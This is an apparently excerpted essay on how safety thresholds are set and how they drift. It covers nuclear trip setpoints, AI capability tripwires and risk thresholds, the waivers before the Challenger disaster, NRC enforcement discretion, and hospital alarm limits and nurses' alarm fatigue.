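The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for calculating an instrument's setpoint from a safety limit. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measurement such as pressure reaches the setpoint. Engineers start from the safety limit, which the plant must not exceed, and model severe accidents to find the analytical limit, the latest point at which protective action can begin and still succeed. The analytical limit is reached before the safety limit because conditions keep worsening while the instruments respond and the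 control rods move into place.

The analytical limit normally assumes a perfect instrument, according to ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a guide from a professional society for measurement and control. The setpoint must therefore also allow for inaccurate readings. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), written for a planned reactor, works through an example with a high-pressure trip.

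| Level | Pressure (pounds per square inch) | How engineers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 1,047.0 | From the accident analysis |
| Limiting setpoint | 1,015.6 | Subtract 31.4 for instrument uncertainty |
| Setpoint in use | 960.6 | Subtract a further 55.0 as a margin |

The figure of 31.4 combines seven sources of error. The largest are the sensor's surroundings, at 27.5, and its drift between calibrations, at 13.75. The engineers square the errors, add the squares and take the square root, because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. Adding all seven directly would give 51.8. Errors that always act in the same direction do not cancel, so the method adds those in full.

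The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a 2018 standard for these calculations. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains that the allowance for each random error must cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. If there are too few data for that, engineers must choose a value large enough to bound the error and record their reasons. A lack of data therefore leads to a more cautious setpoint, and a later reviewer can check the engineers' reasons.

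Instruments drift too, though for physical reasons. ISA first developed its standard in the mid-1970s, after many plants reported that trip settings had drifted out of their permitted range because the allowance for drift was too small. Technicians now test the settings at intervals. In the Babcock & Wilcox example, they would have to act if they found the trip set above 975.7. The planted test cases described earlier are a similar check on human watchers, because they show how far the criterion has moved before a real danger exposes the change.

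The nuclear method treats protection of the analytical limit as a requirement. Unlike the likelihood-ratio rule, it does not weigh missed alarms against false ones, and it assigns no explicit loss to a needless shutdown. It accounts for false alarms through the operating margin, the gap between the setpoint and the highest pressure in normal running. If that gap is small, engineers may have to reduce the discretionary margin, sometimes to zero, but they keep the allowance for instrument uncertainty.

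An analyst who combines the two methods has to avoid counting the same error twice. In the worked example, the hills already include any random measurement error present when the scores were collected. A further margin should cover only errors that the hills leave out, such as those from a test that has since begun to read low. A margin of 0.3 would lower the threshold from 0.19 to −0.11 and raise false alarms from 42% to 54% of safe cases. If the margin proved unnecessary, the average cost would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63.

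Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, which is an important measurement error. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky warns that a model may show a dangerous ability only when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. He describes a "buffer", in which developers act when tests suggest that the ability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

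The buffer also gives a developer time to build safeguards. If its models gain 0.1 points a month on some test and new safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to start building them when the models score 0.6 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles in speed, the buffer has to be 1.2 points, so one based on last year's pace may be too small.

### Thresholds in words

AI developers seldom have the numbers for such a calculation, so they describe a dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and commit to safeguards if a model acquires it. In 2024, most proposed tripwires came from companies that had published little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky, who disclosed financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested criteria for choosing them more openly.

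The calculation starts with a credible threat model, in which wide release of an AI model with the ability would add to the risks society already faces. The possible damage must also be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. For comparison, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions in lost output.

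Another criterion is that the safeguards should be difficult or expensive. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, if a precaution takes almost no money or effort, β is close to zero and the policy with the lowest expected loss is to take the precaution in every case. A threshold is useful only when acting too early would be a serious burden. Karnofsky accordingly recommends adopting easy, inexpensive safeguards as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible.

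A tripwire also has to be described precisely enough to guide a test. Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, people without special expertise might attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, with the model's help.

Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were far easier than limit evals. Failing an easy test is reassuring because a model that fails is very unlikely to have the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. As models improve, more of them pass, and the test becomes less useful for telling dangerous models from harmless ones. Even passing a limit eval would not prove that a model could cause harm outside the laboratory. But Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility of danger when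 a model passes one, and act on it, because no better test would be available.

Karnofsky also asks whether each ability might emerge fairly soon, which keeps the list short. The tripwires cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the others, and presents the list as a sketch that further analysis might overturn.

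These criteria consider much the same factors as the formula, but they do not produce a number. Two people could agree on every criterion and still disagree about whether a 1% chance of disaster is "nontrivial". The criterion can therefore drift even if the wording stays the same.

### A limit on risk or a limit on capability

An organisation can state how much harm it will tolerate instead of naming an ability. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the ability, whether they can get access, and how well society can defend itself.

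A hypothetical example shows how to derive a capability threshold from a threat model. Suppose that a regulator will tolerate one additional successful attack per century, and that the threat model predicts ten groups a year attempting an attack with an AI model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, since 10 × 0.001 is 0.01 additional attacks a year, or one per century. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would raise the chance of success by that much.

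The answer depends heavily on the guessed number of groups. With one group a year, the permitted rise would be one percentage point. Either figure is hard to test. If unaided novices always fail and aided ones succeed one time in a thousand, a trial would need about 3,000 aided participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If aided novices succeed one time in a hundred, it would need about 300. Developers therefore have to rely on easier tasks and argue about what the results imply for the whole route.

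Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled, because they refer directly to harm and allow a common standard for, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but capability thresholds are easier to check. Koessler and colleagues also think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for any decision to rest on a risk threshold alone.

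Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are vulnerable to different kinds of drift. A company that has fixed a risk threshold cannot later decide that a higher risk is acceptable. But it has a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that uncertainty in risk estimates makes this easy. A capability threshold gives the company less freedom to do this, but it can go out of date, because the same ability becomes more dangerous if more people want to misuse it and less dangerous if defences improve. Periodically comparing the threshold with a new risk estimate could reveal this.

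Capability thresholds were still the usual choice at the end of 2025, when METR found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared. Microsoft preferred qualitative levels because they were flexible, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

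### Inputs that nobody has observed

For a catastrophe that has never happened, analysts have no outcome data on the probability of danger, the cost of a miss or the scores that dangerous cases would produce. Without those scores, d′ is also a guess. Analysts can observe the scores of apparently safe cases and part of the cost of a false alarm, such as the price of extra safeguards. The next table shows how the worked example changes when one input at a time is ten times larger or smaller.

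| Input changed | Threshold | Hits, as a share of dangerous cases | False alarms, as a share of safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 96% | 42% |
| Danger in 0.1% of cases | 1.35 | 74% | 9% |
| Danger in 10% of cases | −1.01 | 99.9% | 84% |
| Miss 50 times as costly | 1.34 | 74% | 9% |
| Miss 5,000 times as costly | −0.96 | 99.8% | 83% |
| d′ = 0.2 | −8.00 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| d′ = 20 | 9.92 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

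A tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the threshold by 1.15 points, more than half the distance between the centres of the two distributions. A tenfold change in the probability of danger has nearly the same effect. An analyst who thinks that danger is present in 1 case in 1,000 will therefore set a threshold that misses 26% of dangerous cases, while one who thinks it is present in 1 in 100 will miss 3.5%.

 

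Errors in the estimates of how common danger is and how costly a miss is can cancel or compound. If danger is ten times rarer than the analyst thought but a miss is ten times as costly, the right threshold hardly moves. If danger is ten times as common and a miss is ten times as costly, the right threshold is 2.3 points lower, a shift larger than the distance between the peaks of the two score distributions. A threshold fixed on the original estimates would then let through many cases that deserved an alarm.

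A tenfold error in d′ has a larger effect. At 0.2, the evidence is almost worthless and the best policy is to treat every case as dangerous. At 20, the two distributions are so far apart that almost any threshold between them would work. Smaller increases in d′ also make errors in the other estimates matter less. If 1% of cases are dangerous and d′ is 4, the best threshold catches 99% of the dangerous cases, and a threshold set for a rate ten times lower still catches 97%. With a d′ of 2, the same change cuts hits from 96% to 74%. An organisation that cannot find out how likely a catastrophe is may therefore gain more from improving its tests than from refining its estimate of the probability.

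Karnofsky suggests several substitutes for the missing data, including panels of forecasters, historical cases and explicit models like those economists use to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. Deciding how bad each kind of error would be remains partly a matter of values. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

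Experiments are more useful for estimating how dangerous cases would score. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes trials in which a human expert, playing the part of a future AI model, advises novices by text message as they attempt safe laboratory tasks. Comparing their results with those of a group working without the expert gives some idea of how much a model with expert knowledge would help, and the transcripts can supply questions for quicker tests. If a human adviser is a fair stand-in for a dangerous model, developers can estimate what a dangerous result would look like before they have such a model.

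## What keeps a threshold from being moved or waived

A threshold gives little protection if people can set it aside whenever it becomes inconvenient. Binding therefore has to cover more than the written number, because drift can get past a threshold by four routes:

1. People change the number.
2. They keep the number but waive it, giving permission to proceed on one occasion.
3. They reinterpret the measurement, so that a case that would once have crossed the threshold no longer counts.
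4. They weaken the response, so that less happens when a case does cross.

On a hospital ward, for example, managers might lower the written oxygen limit from 90% to 85%. Other changes would leave the written limit at 90%. A nurse might silence the alarm for one restless patient for a night. Staff might start to put most low readings down to a loose sensor, or believe the readings but take ten minutes to reach the bed instead of one. Any of these can be the right thing to do (sensors do come loose, for instance), so an organisation can't forbid them all.

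### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Crews at the launch site assembled each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The joint connecting the nozzle had its own pair of rings.

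According to the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol then calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and showed in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. On that basis NASA recorded the problem as "not a constraint to future launches". The acceptable erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%, and the engineers had calculated the new limit after seeing the damage they would use it to judge.

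NASA had already waived one rule for these joints. It required such a system to survive a failure and still bring the mission to a safe end. In 1982 tests convinced managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, that the joints flexed open under pressure and that this could prevent the second ring from sealing. They reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, and in March 1983, a week before the next launch, NASA headquarters approved a waiver. Several managers later testified that they had still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

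The damage became harder to dismiss in 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had held, but it was eroded too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded by placing a "launch constraint" on all later flights. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

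Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. An entry in the problem record, read out at a Presidential Commission hearing, described the problem as "not considered a constraint to 51F", the first of those flights. Mulloy explained that a constraint meant checking before each launch whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Every shuttle that came back with damaged rings added to the experience managers used to judge the next flight, so only damage worse than anything the shuttle had already survived would clearly have failed the test.

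NASA did take one corrective step by raising the air pressure used to check the nozzle rings for leaks. At the old pressure, putty in the joint could hide a ring that did not seal. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with damage or leakage at the nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second.

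The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette and paraphrased the reasoning as "We can lower our standards a little bit because we got away with it". The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last one were compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly have accepted. By the formula given earlier, if the joint had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, all 24 flights would still come back safely 79% of the time. If the chance were 4%, they would do so 38% of the time.

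Most of those flights also took place in warmer weather. The O-rings in the field joints had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all 4 of those at 63°F or below. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no visible pattern on their own. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching in such cold. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay.

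The constraint would have been a poor safeguard even without the waivers. Mulloy had recorded it for the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to him that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for one joint, it was at least suspect for the other.

Few people were in a position to object. The Presidential Commission found that senior NASA officials did not know about the constraint or its waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake. Because of it, nobody raised the constraint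 at the final reviews, and Challenger flew without a recorded waiver.

### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct but came to think it was not one. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she changed her mind when she discovered that actions the Commission had called violations followed NASA's own procedures. A launch constraint required an extra review but did not stop flights. A waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk" had shocked Feynman when he found it in the booster charts, but it also appeared in charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining before each launch were acceptable.

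Vaughan found the same sequence from flight to flight. Engineers first treated damage as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared many of the earlier assessments themselves, so the account of cautious engineers overruled by reckless managers describes the final night much better than the years before it.

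The sociologist Peter Meiksins was mostly persuaded by Vaughan's account, but in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997) he objected that insisting that people followed the rules "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Vaughan also had limited access to events at Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, which was extremely unusual and suggests that they may have been more worried beforehand than the surviving documents show.

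Some of Vaughan's corrections to the official account are open to question. She complains that the Presidential Commission reported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray as calling the joint design "unacceptable", when Ray had written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes the memo correctly. The same chapter cites a requirement that launch constraints go to the next level of management, which was not followed in 1985, so the paperwork was less orderly than Vaughan's description of NASA's waivers implies.

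Vaughan's reading is still the more worrying of the two for anyone designing a threshold. Stricter enforcement might have stopped managers who cheated, but if they mostly complied, it would have changed very little, because the procedure itself let one person grant the same exception without limit.

Other safety researchers doubt that departures from procedure reveal much. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of the subject, quotes Sidney Dekker's remark that as many deviations may come before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators working backwards from a disaster will always find deviations. Erik Hollnagel adds that such drift is normally towards success, as people learn to handle conditions the rule-writers did not foresee. These are good reasons not to measure danger by counting waivers. They are a weaker defence of NASA's six waivers, because the agency was still trying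 to work out how to fix the joint when it granted them.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its heat shield. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. The design did not allow for this, but staff had come to class it as a maintenance issue rather than a threat to the flight. The criterion drifted through this reinterpretation, which required no waiver. *System Effects*, which compares the two accidents, attributes the lack of alarm partly to unexpected things happening to many parts of the shuttle on every mission.

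### Five ways to bind a threshold

Organisations can make a threshold harder to move in several ways, which differ in who can still change it and what evidence a change leaves.

| Device | Who can still change the threshold | How long a change takes | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Whoever controls the setting; technicians may be able to bypass a sensor | Months if the setting is in a licence, minutes for a bypass | Licence amendment or plant log |
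| Limit in a licence | The regulator, usually when the operator applies | Usually months, but days in an emergency | Published amendment |
| Alarm change control | Plant managers, after a technical review | Hours to weeks, depending on the plant | Change request and updated master list |
| Separate authority | The body that sets the level | As long as its review takes | Its written decision |
| Public commitment | The organisation that made it | As long as it takes to approve and publish a new text | Old and new versions, if someone keeps both |

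When crossing a threshold triggers action automatically, nobody gets the chance to decide to wait. In a reactor trip, for example, when enough sensors pass the setpoint, breakers cut the power that holds up the control rods, and in most large reactors the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. Nobody has to agree that the reading is serious, so a run of false alarms cannot make the system slower to respond.

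The machinery can still fail, and people can interfere after it has worked. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers that should have cut the power stayed closed after an automatic signal, and an operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because the operators had pressed the manual button at about the same time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down and emergency cooling started automatically, as designed. The operators then cut back the cooling water because they misread their instruments and thought the system had too much water in it.

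Automatic action also needs a measurement that a machine can make and a response that is safe to trigger by mistake. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive and puts some strain on the plant, but engineers design the plant to withstand it. Few organisations are as well prepared for needlessly evacuating a city or withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

### Limits that only the regulator can change

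The technical specifications attached to an American reactor's licence state which equipment must work, what the operators must do if it does not, and how long they have to do it. If an emergency diesel generator breaks down, for example, the operators commonly have 72 hours to repair it before they must begin shutting down the plant. The response and its deadline are therefore as fixed as the threshold, which makes the fourth route harder to use.

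The plant's owner must apply to the NRC to change these limits. The NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment and at least 60 days' notice before it issues an amendment. In an emergency it can issue one without prior notice, but it will not skip the notice if the owner could have applied in time. Operators may depart from a limit without asking when they must act at once to protect the public.

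The NRC can also issue a notice of enforcement discretion. The limit stays in the licence and the plant breaks it, but the NRC agrees not to enforce it for a short period. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) explains that shutting down a reactor carries its own risks, so obeying a limit can occasionally be more dangerous than exceeding it for a day or two.

The plant's operator must explain why it could not have avoided the problem or applied for an amendment, and what it did about earlier instances. It must also show that it understands the cause and describe how it will keep the risk down in the meantime. The NRC's regional administrator or a delegate decides, normally with headquarters' agreement. If the deadline arrives before the decision, the operator must obey the limit.

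The NRC also puts a number on how much extra risk it will accept. The extra probability of damage to the reactor core should not exceed 5 in 10 million over the whole period:

extra risk = (yearly rate of core damage with the equipment out − normal yearly rate) × length of the period in years

Suppose a broken pump raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 a year. Three days without it would add 3.3 in 10 million, which is within the limit, but five days would add 5.5 in 10 million, which exceeds it. A plant that can't give such figures may argue its case in words, which leaves some room for judgement.

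The NRC rules out this kind of discretion for planned maintenance, for a violation that has already happened and for operation beyond a safety limit. A plant also cannot use it to get round an earlier refusal on the same technical grounds. Both sides normally talk on a recorded telephone line and put their positions in writing within two working days. Inspectors then follow up, and the NRC may still penalise the plant for whatever caused the problem. If Mulloy had worked under such rules, someone outside the booster project would have made each decision, and the second request would have had to account for the first.

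The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists the notices by plant and date. There were 20 in 2003, no more than 5 in any year since 2015, and 2 in 2025 up to early December. Only two entries since 2000 are marked as denied, but the list leaves out plants that dropped the idea after an informal call, so it may make the NRC look more lenient than it is. Wolf Creek in Kansas has received eight notices since 2007. They may concern unrelated faults, but a reader can see the repetition and look up the letters, which nobody at NASA headquarters could do with the waivers of 1985.

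The arrangement depends on the regulator keeping its own criterion fixed. In 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently and set up a team to review it, according to the NRC's *Issue 180 Notice Enforcement Discretion*. A regulator can also relax enforcement for many plants at once. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, told NRC staff that they need not cite plants for certain failures to make non-emergency reports, although the reporting rule itself remained in force. This may be a sensible way to treat minor lapses, and the memorandum is signed and public, but someone who read only the rule would not know that enforcement had changed.

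A threshold can fail even when the written limit stays the same, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Its licence allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor vessel or the pipes connected to it. For years workers found rust and deposits of boric acid from the cooling water, and blamed them on leaking seals above the vessel. In 2001 the NRC asked plants at risk of cracking to inspect their vessels by the end of the year, then let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The inspection revealed that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

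### Lists, separate hands and public promises

Refineries and chemical plants can have thousands of alarms, far too many for a regulator to approve one by one. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set out how a plant can control changes itself. A team reviews each alarm and writes down what it warns of, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. The approved settings go into a master alarm database. Anyone who wants to change a setting must submit a request, and auditors later check whether the plant is following its own procedures.

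The master list is useful mainly because someone can compare it with the settings in the control system and find, for example, a limit that an operator moved during a busy night and nobody moved back. The standards also let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. Because the alarm returns unless someone renews the waiver, shelving is much safer than a waiver that lasts until someone remembers to cancel it.

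Change control protects a threshold less when the people who approve changes are also the people the alarm disturbs. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, the general alarm was set not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, said the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. If so, an auditor comparing the alarm with its approved settings would have found nothing wrong.

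A threshold is harder to move or waive when the people who work under it are not the ones who set it. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. A project manager who wanted a waiver would then need approval from someone with no launch schedule to meet.

Independence does not help much if the outsiders see only what the insiders send them. Vaughan describes how people at the lowest level of NASA's launch review argued all day over packages of engineering charts. By the time these packages reached the top, they had been cut to two pages, were covered in ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. NASA's outside safety bodies inspected only occasionally, and they heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.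 A separate authority therefore needs access to the raw measurements as well as the right to say no.

Publishing a threshold makes it embarrassing to lower, because the organisation has to do so in front of customers, critics and competitors, as AI developers do when they revise their safety frameworks. But publication protects only what outsiders can check, which is usually the wording. Countries that use the euro have promised by treaty to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national income. When France and Germany exceeded the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the disciplinary procedure against them. The limit stayed at 3%, and everyone could see that both countries had exceeded it. The ministers also knew that their own countries might later face the same procedure.

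### After a long quiet period

A reader can test any fixed threshold by imagining that ten uneventful years have passed. The reader can then ask which of the four routes are still open and whether anyone would notice if people used them.

At the end of 1985, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall could revise the erosion permitted in the shuttle boosters, and one manager could waive the launch constraint. Staff could describe new damage as within experience, and when damage crossed the limit, the response was a discussion at the next review. Some of this was recorded, but the people who could stop the flights did not see the records.

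Thresholds are better protected at a modern American reactor, where changing a limit or obtaining a waiver leaves a public document and the licence fixes the response and its deadline. Reinterpretation of the evidence is the hardest to prevent, because it happens before there is anything to report. At Davis-Besse, staff could decide that the deposits came from somewhere else without filling in a form or getting a signature.

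An absence of waivers can therefore mean either that nothing came near the threshold or that people have learned to read the evidence so that nothing does. An outsider can investigate by taking the few cases from the quiet years that came closest to crossing and asking someone who was not involved to judge them again from the original measurements. Planted test cases, like those used with baggage screeners, test both the judgement and the response. If the organisation keeps no measurements from cases that stayed below the threshold, nobody can tell whether the third route has been used.

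## Fixed alarm limits in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study how fixed thresholds work in practice, because their monitors log every alarm and patients deteriorate often enough for researchers to compare the alarms with what happened next. A hospital can keep a written limit unchanged for years, but it has much less control over whether staff act on it.

### Who sets the limits

A new bedside monitor comes with alarm limits set by the manufacturer. Manufacturers deliberately accept many false alarms when choosing these limits, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023). A hospital unit can replace them with its own defaults, which apply to every new patient. Staff can also set limits for an individual patient. For example, someone with chronic lung disease may have a usual oxygen saturation of 89%, which would set off a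 low-oxygen alarm set at 90% all day.

Early warning scores combine several vital signs. As *Clinical Sign-Based Rapid Response Team Call Criteria* explains, staff give each sign points according to how abnormal it is, and the total determines the response. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), published by the Royal College of Physicians in 2012, covers breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness, with extra points for patients receiving oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and 7 an emergency one. A score can pick up a patient who is slightly abnormal on every measure but crosses no single limit. However, staff have to take the measurements, and on an ordinary ward they may do so only every few hours.

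Experts advise intensive care staff to set alarm limits for each patient, but staff often keep the defaults. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues write in *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* (2023) that limits commonly stay at the manufacturer's presets or carry over from the previous shift. In the Helsinki operating rooms that Jämsä and colleagues studied, only 1.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition came from limits that staff had changed.

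### What happens when the limits change

In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) examined a month of alarms in five American units. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. The default heart-rate limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute. Staff changed them for only 51% of the patients who set off the heart-rate alarm, and the median time to the first change was 17.9 hours.

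The changes were also too small to help. Staff typically raised the upper limit by 5 beats and lowered the lower one by 1, and the alarms were about as frequent afterwards as before. In one case somebody lowered a limit from 50 to 48, and the alarm sounded another 41 times in the next 2.6 hours.

Staff changed the limits sooner when the alarm sounded more often. This suggests that noise prompted many of the changes, though frequent alarms can also mean that the default does not suit the patient. The hospital did limit these changes in one useful way, by having the monitors return to the default settings whenever a new patient arrived, so a change made for one patient could not carry over to the next.

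Loosening the limits for everyone has a larger effect. The next table gives estimates for the oxygen alarm from the Helsinki unit and from *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*. That paper simulated different settings on 962 patients' records and also cited an earlier study by Welch of patients recovering from surgery.

| Patients | Change to the oxygen alarm | Fall in alarms |
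|---|---|---|
| Gynaecological surgery, Helsinki | Limit lowered from 90% to 88% | Up to 30% |
| Gynaecological surgery, Helsinki | 10 seconds' extra delay, limit unchanged | Up to 42% |
| Gynaecological surgery, Helsinki | Both | Up to 55% |
| Recovering from surgery (Welch) | Limit lowered from 90% to 88% | 45% |
| Recovering from surgery (Welch) | The same, with a 15-second delay | 70% |
| Intensive care (simulation) | From 90% with a 15-second delay to 88% with a 25-second delay | 62% |

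The Helsinki figures are upper bounds because they assume that oxygen readings would have fallen no further after an alarm began. Of 437 low-oxygen alarms, 131 began at a reading of 89% or 90%, and a limit of 88% would have silenced all of these only if that assumption held. Jämsä and colleagues could not tell from the monitor's log which readings would have kept falling or which alarms had warned of real danger, so nobody could say how many real warnings the hospital would lose along with the false alarms.

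With a 10-second delay, the alarm still sounds for any lasting fall in oxygen, only slightly later, whereas with a lower limit it may never sound for a patient who settles at 89%. A delay can also improve the evidence behind an alarm, because it takes into account how long the reading stays low as well as how low it goes. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of the 565,413 alarms in the Kenyan neonatal unit mentioned earlier lasted 30 seconds or less. Jämsä and colleagues also favour a delay, because they expect it to reduce alarms more effectively than new limits would. They caution that some short alarms, such as those for a missed heartbeat, could still matter.

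The argument for setting limits for individual patients is that a few patients cause most of the alarms. In the simulation, 10% of patients accounted for 57% of the oxygen alarms at the 90% limit. But their alarms came in bursts, and 61% of all three-hour periods had none. A limit that staff loosen during an afternoon of frequent alarms may therefore be wrong by the evening, unless somebody checks it again.

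A hospital can also switch off whole types of alarm. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) report in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* that they changed 17 monitor settings in a 20-bed heart and transplant unit and retrained the nurses. Alarms fell from 88 to 59 per patient per day. More than 90% of the drop came from alarm types the unit had disabled, most of them for irregular heartbeats. Oxygen alarms did not become less frequent, even though the monitors now averaged the reading over 10 seconds.

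Opinions among the nurses barely changed. Nearly all the nurses still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust in the monitors. The team also found from the alarm log that it had missed one monitor, which still had the old settings. Comparing the settings in use with an approved list, as refineries do, would have revealed the mistake sooner.

### Whether nurses stop responding

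None of these changes controls what a nurse does when the alarm sounds. Researchers have measured how quickly nurses respond after many alarms that needed no action, to find out whether nurses' criterion for responding rises while the written limit stays the same.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers watched the recordings and classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. Many of the others were accurate readings from children who needed no help.

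For each potentially serious alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within (minutes) | Three-quarters answered within (minutes) |
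|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, response times increased across their whole range. On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms about as quickly as before, but after a patient had 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of that patient's remaining alarms.

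This fits alarm fatigue, but a child who sets off 80 alarms may be one of several difficult patients, and the nurse may have been busy with the others. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was.

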